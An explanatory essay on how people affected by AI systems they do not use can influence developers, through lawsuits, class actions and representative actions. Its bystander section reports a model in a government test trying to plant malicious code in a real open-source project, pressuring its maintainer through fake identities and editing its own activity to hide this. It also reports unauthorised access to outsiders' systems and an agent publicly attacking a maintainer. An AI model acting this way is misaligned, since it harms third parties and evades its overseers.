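# Representing the interests of non-users in AI development decisions

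## Who non-users are and what it takes to represent them

Many people are non-users of AI systems, meaning that a system affects them in some role other than customer or user. Some made or appear in the photographs, books and recordings that developers use to train the systems. Others are affected when customers use the finished product to screen their job applications, search for their faces or fake their voices. The term describes a role, not a type of person, so a woman with a ChatGPT account is still a non-user when a stranger uploads her photograph to an image generator.

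Researchers have several names for roughly the same people. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI practice, calls them "impacted non-users". *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) uses "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. This category is wider because it includes activists and some AI practitioners.

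Most of the choices that matter to non-users happen inside companies they have no dealings with. Lawsuits, unions, licensing bodies, regulators, ombudspersons and citizens' panels all give non-users some way to influence those choices, but they differ greatly in what they can make a company do.

### The groups

European data protection law defines a data subject as a living person whom a piece of data identifies or could identify. This includes anyone whose face Clearview AI copied from the open web for the search tool it sells to police. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, point out that one person's decision to share data can also feed inferences that companies use to profile and manipulate many others. Someone who sends their DNA to a private company, for example, exposes information about their relatives too. Asking every data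 subject for consent would therefore still miss people affected by data that someone else shared.

A bystander is a person whom a system observes, acts on or injures while it serves someone else. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in which several models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI left the models connected to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged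 the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs and found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten runs, out of 43 it made in total. But the maintainer had no say in the decision to open the internet connection or drop the filters, and AISI and GitHub notified the people the model had approached only afterwards. The maintainer may even have been an Anthropic customer, since the project contained a type of file used to instruct Anthropic's coding assistant. The file did not help the maintainer. In later replays, the model often took it as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent.

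A model may harm a bystander even when it can identify the harm. AISI (2026) uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits on its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers replayed the incident in simulation to study how alignment had failed. They edited the summary that a model uses to resume work on a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5, when asked directly, answered more often than not that the attack would harm someone real and lay outside the exercise. Yet it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of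 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in conditions where, if asked, they answered that doing so would cause real harm. The replays all start from one incident with the filters off, so they give no rate for ordinary use, but they make it hard to argue that bystanders need no representative because a model can already tell when it would harm them.

AI agents can also affect bystanders outside safety tests. Anthropic (2026) recounts how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

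An impersonation target is a person whose face, voice or identity a system imitates without their consent. At Westfield High School in New Jersey, students used AI to make fake nude images of classmates. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), which traces 43 disputes over AI systems, reports that school officials suggested the pictures had been deleted and were no longer circulating, while the harm to the students' reputations and feelings continued. The classmates had not chosen the tool or its settings, and neither had the people whom users of the chatbot Grok digitally undressed in pictures.

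Two more groups fit these descriptions badly. The first is people whom a system makes or helps make decisions about. When an employer screens applicants with AI, the employer is the customer and the applicants are non-users. Job seekers sued Workday, which sells such tools, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The court rejected Workday's defence that it only supplied software and that employers did the hiring. Pi and colleagues still list the case as unresolved, which they attribute to responsibility being spread across thousands of applicants and many employers. The second group is people who live beside data centres, some of whom could not learn the details of a project because their elected representatives had signed non-disclosure agreements. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) recommends giving communities near AI infrastructure formal ways to influence decisions,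 instead of consulting them occasionally.

### The decisions that reach them

A development decision is a developer's choice about training data, model behaviour, safeguards, release, or changes after release. Developers make these choices roughly in that order.

| Decision | What the developer settles | Non-users whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which pictures, recordings and texts go in, and whether anyone may refuse | Data subjects, authors and performers; people whom others' data helps to profile |
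| Model behaviour | What the model will do, and refuse to do, in pursuit of a task | Bystanders; impersonation targets; people whom a system assesses |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring, limits on tools and internet access | Bystanders; impersonation targets |
| Release | Who gets the system, when, and for which purposes | All of these, and neighbours of data centres through the demand for computing |
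| Later changes | Repairs, retraining, withdrawal, deletion, notice to the injured | Anyone whom the system has already harmed or may harm again |

Neighbours of data centres are hurt most by the choice of a site, which is a building decision. The five choices in the table affect them only through the amount of computing that training and release require. In the maintainer's case, Anthropic had trained the model and let a trusted tester switch the filters off, but AISI chose the open connection. A representative who could reach only the developer would have missed AISI's part in the problem.

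The order matters because objections become harder to meet as a project goes on. Leaving a photograph out of a collection before training takes almost no effort. After training, the photograph has already influenced the model, and reliably removing that influence may require retraining.

### Why ordinary channels miss them

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it from within, which he called voice. Exit puts pressure on a company by reducing its revenue. Voice is the option left to dissatisfied customers or members who cannot leave, according to a passage quoted in strategy+business' *Exit strategies*. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies both ideas to everyone an AI system affects, and proposes checking whether people can fully withdraw from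 the system and whether they have a competing system to switch to.

Most non-users cannot leave a product they never used, and switching to a rival does nothing about what other people do with the first one. Their voice is also weak because, unlike customers, they cannot back a complaint with an implied threat to cancel. A person in a scraped photograph, for example, has no subscription. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users campaigned to get it back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) explains in Hirschman's terms that people who felt their AI companion could not move to another provider had only collective pressure left. Even these users had more leverage than most non-users, because they were customers and OpenAI had a commercial reason to care what they thought.

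Economists call a cost external when it falls on someone outside the transaction. The maker of an image tool pays for chips and staff, and its customer pays a subscription, but neither party's accounts include the harm to the student in the fake picture. Good intentions inside the company are of limited help. Partnership on AI observes that small teams with close deadlines and limited budgets easily neglect the inclusion of users and other stakeholders. Non-users are the easiest to neglect because nobody on the team ever meets them.

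### Should everyone affected have a say?

In its modern form, the all-affected principle in political theory is that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian that what touches all must be approved by all.

It is hard to list the people a decision affects, because that depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who takes part. Robert Goodin's 2007 article "Enfranchising All-Affected Interests" avoids this circularity by counting everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Nearly everyone in the world would then get a vote, through representatives, on nearly every decision, including the release of a general-purpose AI model. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but treats this as an objection to the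 principle, because theorists wanted it to set the boundaries of an electorate and on this reading it sets none. Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its best-known modern wording, had already anticipated a similar problem when he recalled a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Dahl also asked whether people who are more affected should get more say, which is hard to reconcile with one person, one vote.

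The all-affected principle can be narrowed to make it usable. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* limits the entitlement to people whose essential interests in self-development and self-determination are at stake. Fung and Gray describe versions in which people's influence grows with their stake in a decision, or in which decision-makers only have a duty to review the effects on outsiders. Most of the contributors to their volume also apply the principle beyond governments, including to companies. In its most modest use, the principle flags a decision for investigation when it damages the important interests of someone who has no influence over it.

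In *Defining the demos*, Saunders instead argues that democracy concerns people acting together. Outsiders don't have to join the electorate to be protected from harm, because the remedy is to limit what the deciders may do, much as each person's freedom ordinarily stops at injury to others.

The modest versions seem enough for AI. One can hold that someone should have thought about the maintainer before AISI opened the connection without calling for a global electorate. The disagreement between Goodin and Saunders matches a difference between institutions. Courts and regulators mostly limit what developers may do to outsiders, while public deliberation and consultation give outsiders some influence over what developers choose.

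### Six tests

An arrangement meant to serve non-users can fail them at several points. Kaminski and Malgieri surveyed American and European laws that bring affected groups into the governance of data and AI, and catalogued how legislators define those groups, who represents them, when they take part, and what information and expertise they get. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) adds the power to sanction. It defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Six tests for such an arrangement follow from this work. The examples from American states concern public agencies, but a company's lawyers can use most of the same tactics.

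1. Standing: who may start the procedure. When disabled residents of Arkansas challenged the algorithm that set their hours of home care, the state argued that they had to exhaust its own complaints process before they could go to court. The state's supreme court disagreed.

2. Information: what the representative can find out, and whether non-users learn that anything has happened to them. Idaho claimed that its formula for disability-care budgets was a trade secret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during tests. One dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. For those seven months the owners could hardly have complained to Anthropic about it.

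3. Timing: whether the procedure comes before the decision, while change is cheap, or after the harm.

4. Binding force: whether the developer has to comply, and who checks. The people who challenged Idaho's formula won a court-ordered replacement in 2017. Pi and colleagues, who followed the dispute across fourteen years, found that the state had still not fully put it in place.

5. Coverage: whom the result protects. Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while it resisted changes to the algorithm, which left everyone who had not sued where they were.

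6. Accountability to those represented: whether non-users can instruct the representative, reject a deal or choose someone else. A lawyer who takes a share of the settlement has interests of his own, and so does a charity that depends on donors. Ajmani and colleagues picture participation as a ladder from being informed, through consent, to agency, on which nobody can skip a rung. People who have never heard of their representative are not on it yet.

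### When a developer gives way

Leverage is the power to make a developer decide differently because ignoring the representative costs more than changing course. In its simplest form the condition is

p × S > C

where p is the chance that a sanction follows if the developer carries on, S is the size of that sanction, and C is the cost of changing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an image company could install a filter against fake pictures of real people for $6 million in engineering and lost subscriptions. If one impersonation target sues with a 30 per cent chance of winning $200,000, the company's expected cost is $60,000, so it doesn't install the filter. If a representative brings 500 such claims together, the joint case is harder to win. The chance of winning falls to 10 per cent, but the amount at stake rises to $100 million. The expected cost is then $10 million, which makes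 installing the filter cheaper.

Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit over pictures its users make, and a filter to prevent them would cost $6 million. If $70 million of the damages is for pictures already made, the filter cannot reduce that part. It can only avoid the other $30 million, an expected saving of $3 million, so a rational company would not install it. The size of a payout is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure a lawsuit puts on a company to change. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can matter more than damages because the penalty for breaking it depends on what the company does next. Delay weakens the pressure too. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, even the full expected loss of $10 million is worth about $4.7 million today if judgment comes in eight years.

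Five of the six tests affect terms in the formula. Without standing or information, p is close to zero, and no sanction is large enough to make up for that. Coverage and binding force raise S, and early timing lowers C. The formula omits the sixth, the representative's accountability. A representative may have plenty of leverage and use it for something non-users never wanted.

The 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied fit this picture fairly well. How the institution weighed the downsides could matter as much as how visible the protest was, or more. Four disputes ended within the year they began, including one over the algorithm that set British A-level grades in 2020. In all four, the harm was plain and the institution had an easy alternative. A strong coalition could not make up for missing enforcement. The researchers chose their cases for variety and good documentation, so the pattern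 is suggestive but can't be used to estimate reliably how often challengers win.

The formula also assumes that the developer calculates its expected losses and can pay any judgment. A start-up with $2 million in the bank will treat a $100 million judgment much like a $2 million one, since it cannot lose more than it has. The formula leaves out reputation too, unless S is stretched to include lost customers, staff resignations and political attention. Survivors of deepfake abuse and their allies campaigned until Congress passed the Take It Down Act. The law is a kind of sanction, but no developer could have put a figure on it beforehand.

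Conviction can also lead an organisation to change course. AISI began tightening its controls on internet access within days of the July incident, and in its report it attributes the change to lessons learned and mentions no claim against it. Staff protests ended Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. But conviction can also make an organisation more determined to refuse. The authorities in São Paulo defended facial recognition in the metro on public safety grounds, and argued that giving it up would cost more than keeping it.

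## Class actions over scraped faces and copied books

A class action is a lawsuit in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. American lawyers have brought class actions for people whose faces Clearview AI scraped, authors whose books Anthropic copied, and people whom Grok users digitally undressed in pictures. The Clearview and Anthropic cases led to settlements. In July 2026, within a week of each other, one court threw out the Clearview settlement and another approved the Anthropic settlement.

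### From complaint to court approval

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in US federal courts. The named plaintiffs file a complaint that describes the wrong and the group they want to represent. A judge can certify that group as a class only if it is too large for its members to join one ordinary lawsuit and they share questions of law or fact. The named plaintiffs must also have claims typical of the group and be able to protect its interests. If the class mainly wants money, the judge must also find that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is the best way to resolve the dispute.

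Certification greatly strengthens the plaintiffs' position, because the defendant then faces claims from the whole class instead of a few people. Sometimes the two sides reach a deal first and ask the judge to certify a class only for the settlement, as they did in the Clearview case.

A settlement binds people who took no part in negotiating it, so the judge reviews it twice. After preliminary approval, an administrator sends notice to the class members, who can claim their share, object or opt out. Those who opt out get nothing from the settlement but can still sue on their own. Objectors stay in the class and ask the judge to reject the deal. Everyone who does not opt out gives up claims against the defendant, including people who never opened the notice.

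The judge may give final approval only to a settlement that is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge must consider how well the plaintiffs and their lawyers represented the class, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, what the class gets given the cost and risk of a trial, and whether the deal treats members equitably relative to one another. By this stage the lawyers on both sides want approval, and often only the objectors argue against it. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, therefore describes the trial judge as effectively a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put the class's interests first.

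### A stake in Clearview

A Clearview customer can upload a photograph of a stranger and find other pictures of that person, with links to the web pages they came from. After *The New York Times* exposed the company's methods in January 2020, people in several states sued. A judicial panel sent eleven of the suits to a federal court in Illinois, where the plaintiffs merged them into one complaint. According to Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the plaintiffs alleged that Clearview had covertly scraped more than three billion photographs.

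The proposed class included everyone in the United States whose facial data was in Clearview's database, but their rights depended on where they lived. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people seek injunctions and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Residents of California, New York and Virginia sued under state laws that were not specific to biometric data. Everyone else relied mainly on unjust enrichment, the argument that Clearview had profited unfairly at their expense.

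Clearview was a start-up without the money to pay the enormous potential damages in Illinois, and settlement talks collapsed in 2022. The mediator, retired judge Wayne Andersen, attested that the company could not pay even tens of millions of dollars. In 2023 the two sides agreed instead that if Clearview went public, merged or was sold, the class would receive the value of a 23 per cent stake, which later investment could dilute. The stake was worth about $51.75 million at a January 2024 valuation of about $225 million.

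A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake to a third party, or demand cash equal to 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the district court's final approval on 20 March 2025. The master had to make that demand by 30 September 2027. For the cash to match the estimated value of the stake, Clearview would have needed revenue of about $304 million in two and a half years, more than the valuation of the whole company. The district judge had not examined Clearview's revenue and made no finding about what the cash option was worth.

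The settlement gave each Illinois resident ten shares of any money it produced, each resident of the other three states five shares, and everyone else one. This example uses invented figures, with $50 million left after fees and 1.5 million people claiming. The last column shows the result if people in the rest of the country had two shares each.

| Where the claimant lives | Claimants | Payment each at 10:5:1 | Payment each at 10:5:2 |
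|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 100,000 | $125.00 | $100.00 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 400,000 | $62.50 | $50.00 |
| Elsewhere | 1,000,000 | $12.50 | $20.00 |

Under the 10:5:1 ratio of shares, people in the rest of the country are two thirds of the claimants and get a quarter of the money. Giving each of them a second share would raise their payment by $7.50 and cut each Illinois claimant's payment by $25. Someone from Illinois therefore has a direct interest in keeping the rest of the country at one share each.

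### The representatives who said no

All eight original class representatives refused the deal. The lead lawyers for the class no longer represented any of them, because a colleague had left the firm and taken them as clients. The lead lawyers implied that the eight refused because their own attorneys disagreed with the lead lawyers over strategy. Some of these attorneys wanted to settle for an injunction alone, while others proposed suing Clearview's customers or litigating until Clearview went bankrupt. The lead lawyers found four new representatives, all from the states with five or ten shares.

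Sixteen class members objected and a coalition of state attorneys general filed a brief against the settlement, but the district judge approved it. Two objectors from the rest of the country, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed with lawyers from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. On 13 July 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval and sent the case back.

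Hamilton, writing for the court, found a conflict of interest that the lead lawyers should have noticed. The fund was fixed, so giving one group more left less for the others, yet nobody in the negotiations had the job of arguing only for people with a single share. The new representatives also belonged to the nationwide class, but this did not resolve the conflict because each of them did better when the nationwide share was small. The court did not find the 10:5:1 ratio unfair. Hamilton thought the ranking of the states might well be right, and that equal shares would have wronged people in Illinois. But without separate representatives and lawyers for the people at the bottom, the court couldn't tell whether one share was fair compensation for their weaker claims. Hamilton also called the replacement of all eight representatives a potential red flag, and told the district court to consider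 the reasons for it if the parties settle again.

The ruling makes class representatives somewhat more accountable. In *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*, Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026) warn companies facing such suits that courts will expect each group with conflicting interests to have its own representative and lawyer in settlement negotiations. But even a separately represented member of the nationwide class cannot vote down the settlement or dismiss the lawyers.

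### Why the court did not insist on an injunction

The objectors' other main complaint was that the deal left Clearview free to carry on. Hamilton answered that a settlement is a compromise, and that the class was unlikely to win an injunction requiring much more than Clearview already had to do. Only Illinois residents could use the biometric law, and an earlier settlement had already restricted the company under it. For everyone else, the objectors could not name any class action over biometric data in which a court had granted an injunction for unjust enrichment. The remedy for that claim is normally money, and the rules for it vary so much between states that a nationwide injunction would be nearly impossible. A trial might also have used up Clearview's assets before the company paid anyone.

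The objectors also argued that a stake ties the victims' payment to the growth of the business they sued to stop. The class may receive more if Clearview sells more searches. Hamilton took the point seriously but concluded that its weight depended on untested privacy claims, and left the future of face searching to legislatures. A footnote in the opinion mentions a proposal to let class members sell their shares to one another. That would help members who did not want to profit from Clearview but would give the company no reason to change anything.

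The reasoning seems sound as a reading of the law, but it means that class actions cannot protect people in most states much more than their legislators have. Even the Illinois claims may now be worth less. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court applied a two-year-old amendment of the biometric law to earlier cases, and that experts expect settlement values to fall.

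The earlier settlement, agreed in May 2022, resolved a suit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, had brought against Clearview in an Illinois state court. A permanent injunction bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers had once included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage, but since the settlement at the latest, Clearview has served only government agencies and their contractors.

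The ACLU's injunction changed who could use the system, which is a release decision, though it gave no one a stake in Clearview. People outside Illinois benefit from that limit too, because a shop that cannot search the database cannot search it for anyone's face. The opt-out helps only people who know about Clearview and object, and at first it covered only Illinois. As new state privacy laws have required, Clearview has since either extended the opt-out to a state, as in California and Virginia, or stopped doing business there. Police still search the database. The injunction also weakened the class action's strongest argument for a further injunction.

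### Books from pirate libraries

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic. *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), by their lawyers at Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, shows how much the case depended on discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Anthropic revealed only shortly before the arguments on class certification that it had downloaded books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It eventually produced more than two million pages. Authors could hardly have learned of the downloads without a lawsuit.

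Anthropic relied on fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that copying books Anthropic had bought and scanned to train its models was fair use. He refused to rule in Anthropic's favour before trial on the books from the pirate libraries. On 17 July he certified a class of people and companies with rights in the pirated books.

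American law allows courts to award a set amount for each infringed work without proof of loss. For the 482,460 books eventually on the list, the total would be about $362 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, and about $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. A court might well have reduced an award that large, but Anthropic still faced a December trial and a possible loss many times larger than if the three authors had sued only for themselves. It asked to appeal and to pause the case. The two sides agreed on terms on 25 August, less than six weeks after certification.

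Anthropic promised $1.5 billion plus interest, in four instalments. The administrator used lists from more than 170 publishers and several writers' organisations to find the copyright owners. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, recorded that notices had reached potential owners of 99.5 per cent of the listed works. Owners claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent of those listed. Book owners are easier to trace because books have identification numbers, publishers and a copyright register, whereas there is no mailing list for the people whose faces appear in three billion photographs.

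Some people still missed the deadline for opting out. The writer Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline. Judge Martínez-Olguín let Esquivel and a co-author opt out late but refused the other late requests. In all, 350 people or companies had opted out on time, which removed 1,802 works from the settlement. The judge overruled all the objections and approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

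### What a book was worth

The lawyers for the class first asked for $300 million in fees and later reduced the request to $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín thought even that would be a windfall for the hours they had worked. Their time was worth about $27.1 million at their normal rates, and the judge awarded roughly 3.75 times that, or $101.5 million. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* puts the award at about $2,953 an hour. The three class representatives received $15,000 each instead of the $50,000 requested.

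The payment for each book depends on what remains and how many works people claimed. The author Courtney Milan did the sum in posts that appear in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. Leaving out interest, and with amounts in millions of dollars, it is

(1,500 − 101.56 fees − 2.64 expenses − 18.22 administration − 0.05 representatives) ÷ 0.44049 million works ≈ $3,127 per work

Every additional claim reduced everyone else's payment. The Authors Guild (2026), a writers' organisation, calculated that the payment would have been about $4,876 if claims had stopped in March 2026, when owners had claimed only 54 per cent of the works. The Guild nevertheless urged more authors to claim.

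Many authors will receive only half of the $3,127, or about $1,564. For non-educational books, the settlement proposed an equal split between author and publisher wherever the publisher still held rights, though claimants could ask for a different split. Bloomsbury told investors that the list included 14,087 of its titles, which Writer Beware estimates will bring the publisher about $21 million. One writer quoted by Writer Beware lost the payment on three books because the publisher had never registered them, and that publisher was due half the money for two others that it had registered.

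Authors and publishers both wanted money from Anthropic but had competing claims to it, much like the claimants from Illinois and elsewhere in the Clearview case. The Anthropic settlement paid the same amount for every work and left the owners to divide it according to their contracts, with a court-appointed special master to handle disputes. Two objectors argued that the arrangement for disputes was inadequate or would favour publishers, but the judge disagreed.

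Distribution has been slow. *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) reported in September that only works whose owners all agreed on how to divide the money would qualify for the first round of payments. The administrator later scheduled that round for the week of 23 November, according to its official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The first instalment is $2,203.56 per work. The rest depends on Anthropic's last deposit, which was due within 30 days of its stock market flotation in November, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

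Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms have appealed against their exclusion from the lawyers' fees. Writer Beware reports that a class member filed an appeal on 31 August over the size of the payments, the lawyers' fees and the treatment of unregistered books. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out, including Esquivel, have brought their own lawsuits.

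### Who was left out, and what stayed the same

The class included only books with an identification number and a US copyright registration. The owner must have registered the book within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication. These conditions kept the case simple, because owners who register in time can seek the fixed awards without proving a loss. They also excluded many writers whose books were in the same pirate libraries. Several Italian publishers unsuccessfully asked the court to widen the class. People outside the class had no standing to object, although Authors Alliance observes that the most substantial objections came from them.

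Hamilton cites a 2011 case about articles in electronic databases, in which the settlement paid least for a category of works defined by registration status, and nobody represented only the owners of those works. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the settlement for the same reason as in Clearview. The Anthropic settlement avoided this conflict by excluding the owners of unregistered books. They kept their right to sue, but without the fixed awards their claims are worth much less, and few could afford a lawsuit over one book.

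Class members gave up only claims about downloading and copying up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything Anthropic does after that date, and over what its models produce. The Clearview release was much broader, covering every claim the plaintiffs could have brought in the case.

Besides paying, Anthropic must destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, unless it is legally required to keep them. It stated that neither collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially, so no model had to be withdrawn or retrained. Objectors had asked for more, including deletion of models, credit for sources in Claude's answers, licences for future training and an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín held that these requests went beyond what the class could obtain through the settlement. Anthropic can still buy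 a book, scan it and train on it without asking the author.

### Whether damages deter

The Authors Guild sees the settlement as a warning, concluding in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) that downloading from pirate sites on an industrial scale now "carries a hefty price tag". One objection is that a rich company can treat that price as a cost of doing business. The settlement is less than 2 per cent of the IPO figure in the headline of Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

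The settlement is better compared with the cost of getting the books lawfully than with Anthropic's wealth, because a developer deciding how to get books will weigh that cost against the likely penalty. If buying and scanning a book cost $30, an invented figure, the 482,460 listed books would have cost about $14.5 million, roughly a hundredth of the settlement. At $3,100 a work, piracy becomes the more expensive choice once the chance of having to pay exceeds about 1 per cent. After this case, the chance for a registered book is surely higher than that. The release covers only past conduct, so Anthropic could face a new claim if it did the same again.

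The damages probably deter piracy, at least of registered books, but they do much less for an author who objects to the training itself. The developer's cheapest lawful option is to buy one copy, which earns the author the royalty on one sale and gives them no right to refuse. Alsup is a district judge, so his fair use ruling does not bind other judges, and another court may disagree. Until one does, the settlement gives developers very little reason to negotiate with authors.

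The Clearview settlement would have deterred even less. A payment of 17 per cent of revenue works like a temporary tax, and a company whose profit on a contract exceeds the payment will keep selling. The class also could not have required Clearview to stop later or scrape fewer faces. Under the ACLU's injunction, by contrast, selling searches to a shop would violate a court order, however profitable the sale.

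## Court orders sought for people who never used the system

The Clearview and Anthropic class actions mostly produced money, or the promise of it, for things the companies had already done. People whose pictures strangers altered with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also need a court order to stop it from happening again. A Dutch foundation obtained an order against xAI five weeks after applying for one. An American woman who had sued a month before the foundation applied was still arguing in September about which state should hear her case.

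### The Grok episode

Grok runs as an app, on a website and inside the social network X, where users can tag it in a post and get a public reply. On or around 29 December 2025 Musk announced that it could edit pictures that other people had posted on X. Users quickly began asking it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated from a sample that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, or about 190 a minute. Of these, 23,338 appeared to depict children, according to the figures in Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). *The New York Times* conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualised images over nine days, counting only those of women.

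xAI had some warning. In Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), lawyers for one of the women quote an xAI employee who wrote in July 2025 that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team. In August xAI released an image generator with a "spicy" mode, and a reporter who asked for pictures of the singer Taylor Swift got topless videos without having requested nudity. xAI nevertheless opened image generation to all X users in December.

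On 8 or 9 January the company restricted the feature to paying subscribers. Researchers estimated on 9 January that Grok was still making 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour. That is far below the average of about 11,000 an hour over the previous 11 days, although the two counts may not be comparable. Berger Montague objects that xAI had begun charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. On 14 January X announced technical measures against editing real people into revealing clothes. Two days later *The Guardian* could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis. xAI's lawyers later wrote that stricter safeguards had applied worldwide since at least 20 January.

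All these changes came before any court had ruled on Grok, so public anger and the threat of regulation probably did more than litigation to cause them. The courts had to deal with the problems the changes didn't fix.

### A foundation sues in Amsterdam

A representative action is a lawsuit that an organisation brings in its own name to protect the interests of a group. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, sued after concluding that regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. On 4 February it wrote to xAI and to the American and Irish companies that run X, demanding an end to undressed pictures of real people made without their consent and to child sexual abuse material. At first nobody answered. On 19 February Offlimits applied for interim relief, a fast procedure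 in which a judge gives a provisional ruling. The judge heard the case on 12 March and ruled on 26 March.

Offlimits first had to show that it was entitled to sue. Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code allows a foundation to protect the similar interests of other people in court if its articles of association commit it to those interests and it safeguards them sufficiently. The foundation must normally have, among other things, a supervisory body and some way for the people it represents to take part in decisions. A judge can waive some of these requirements for an organisation that pursues a public interest and claims no damages. The judge did so in this case, so Offlimits did not have to name its supporters or prove that it had enough of them. No woman had to identify herself as the person in the pictures, and the case could cover people of whom no undressed pictures had been made yet.

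The waiver makes it easier to sue but leaves the foundation less accountable. Impersonation targets had no vote on what Offlimits asked for and could not have replaced it. But they had less to lose than the members of an American class, because Offlimits took no cut of a payout and did not give up anyone's claim to damages. Funding is the weak point, since the judge ordered the companies to pay only €2,226.57 in costs, surely much less than the case cost. Offlimits had the support of Fonds Slachtofferhulp, a Dutch fund for victims, and a foundation without such a backer might not have sued.

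The main legal argument was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, and Grok processes that data when it edits the photograph. xAI's European privacy policy names xAI as the controller, the party legally responsible for processing the data of people in the Netherlands. Grok did not check whether the person in the picture had consented. The argument also covers people who have never opened Grok, because the GDPR protects the person in the picture whether or not they have a contract with the company. It does not cover sexual images of invented children, who are not data subjects. For those images, Offlimits relied on general tort law, and the judge held that helping people to generate them breaches unwritten standards of proper conduct.

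The companies answered that they shared the foundation's aims and had already met them. In a letter of 6 March, their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without consent. On 9 March, after a meeting with those lawyers, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him slowly undressing. Grok made the video. The judge wrote that this happened on the same day as the denial, though the judgment elsewhere dates the letter to 6 March. The discrepancy does little to help xAI, because it maintained the denial at the hearing.

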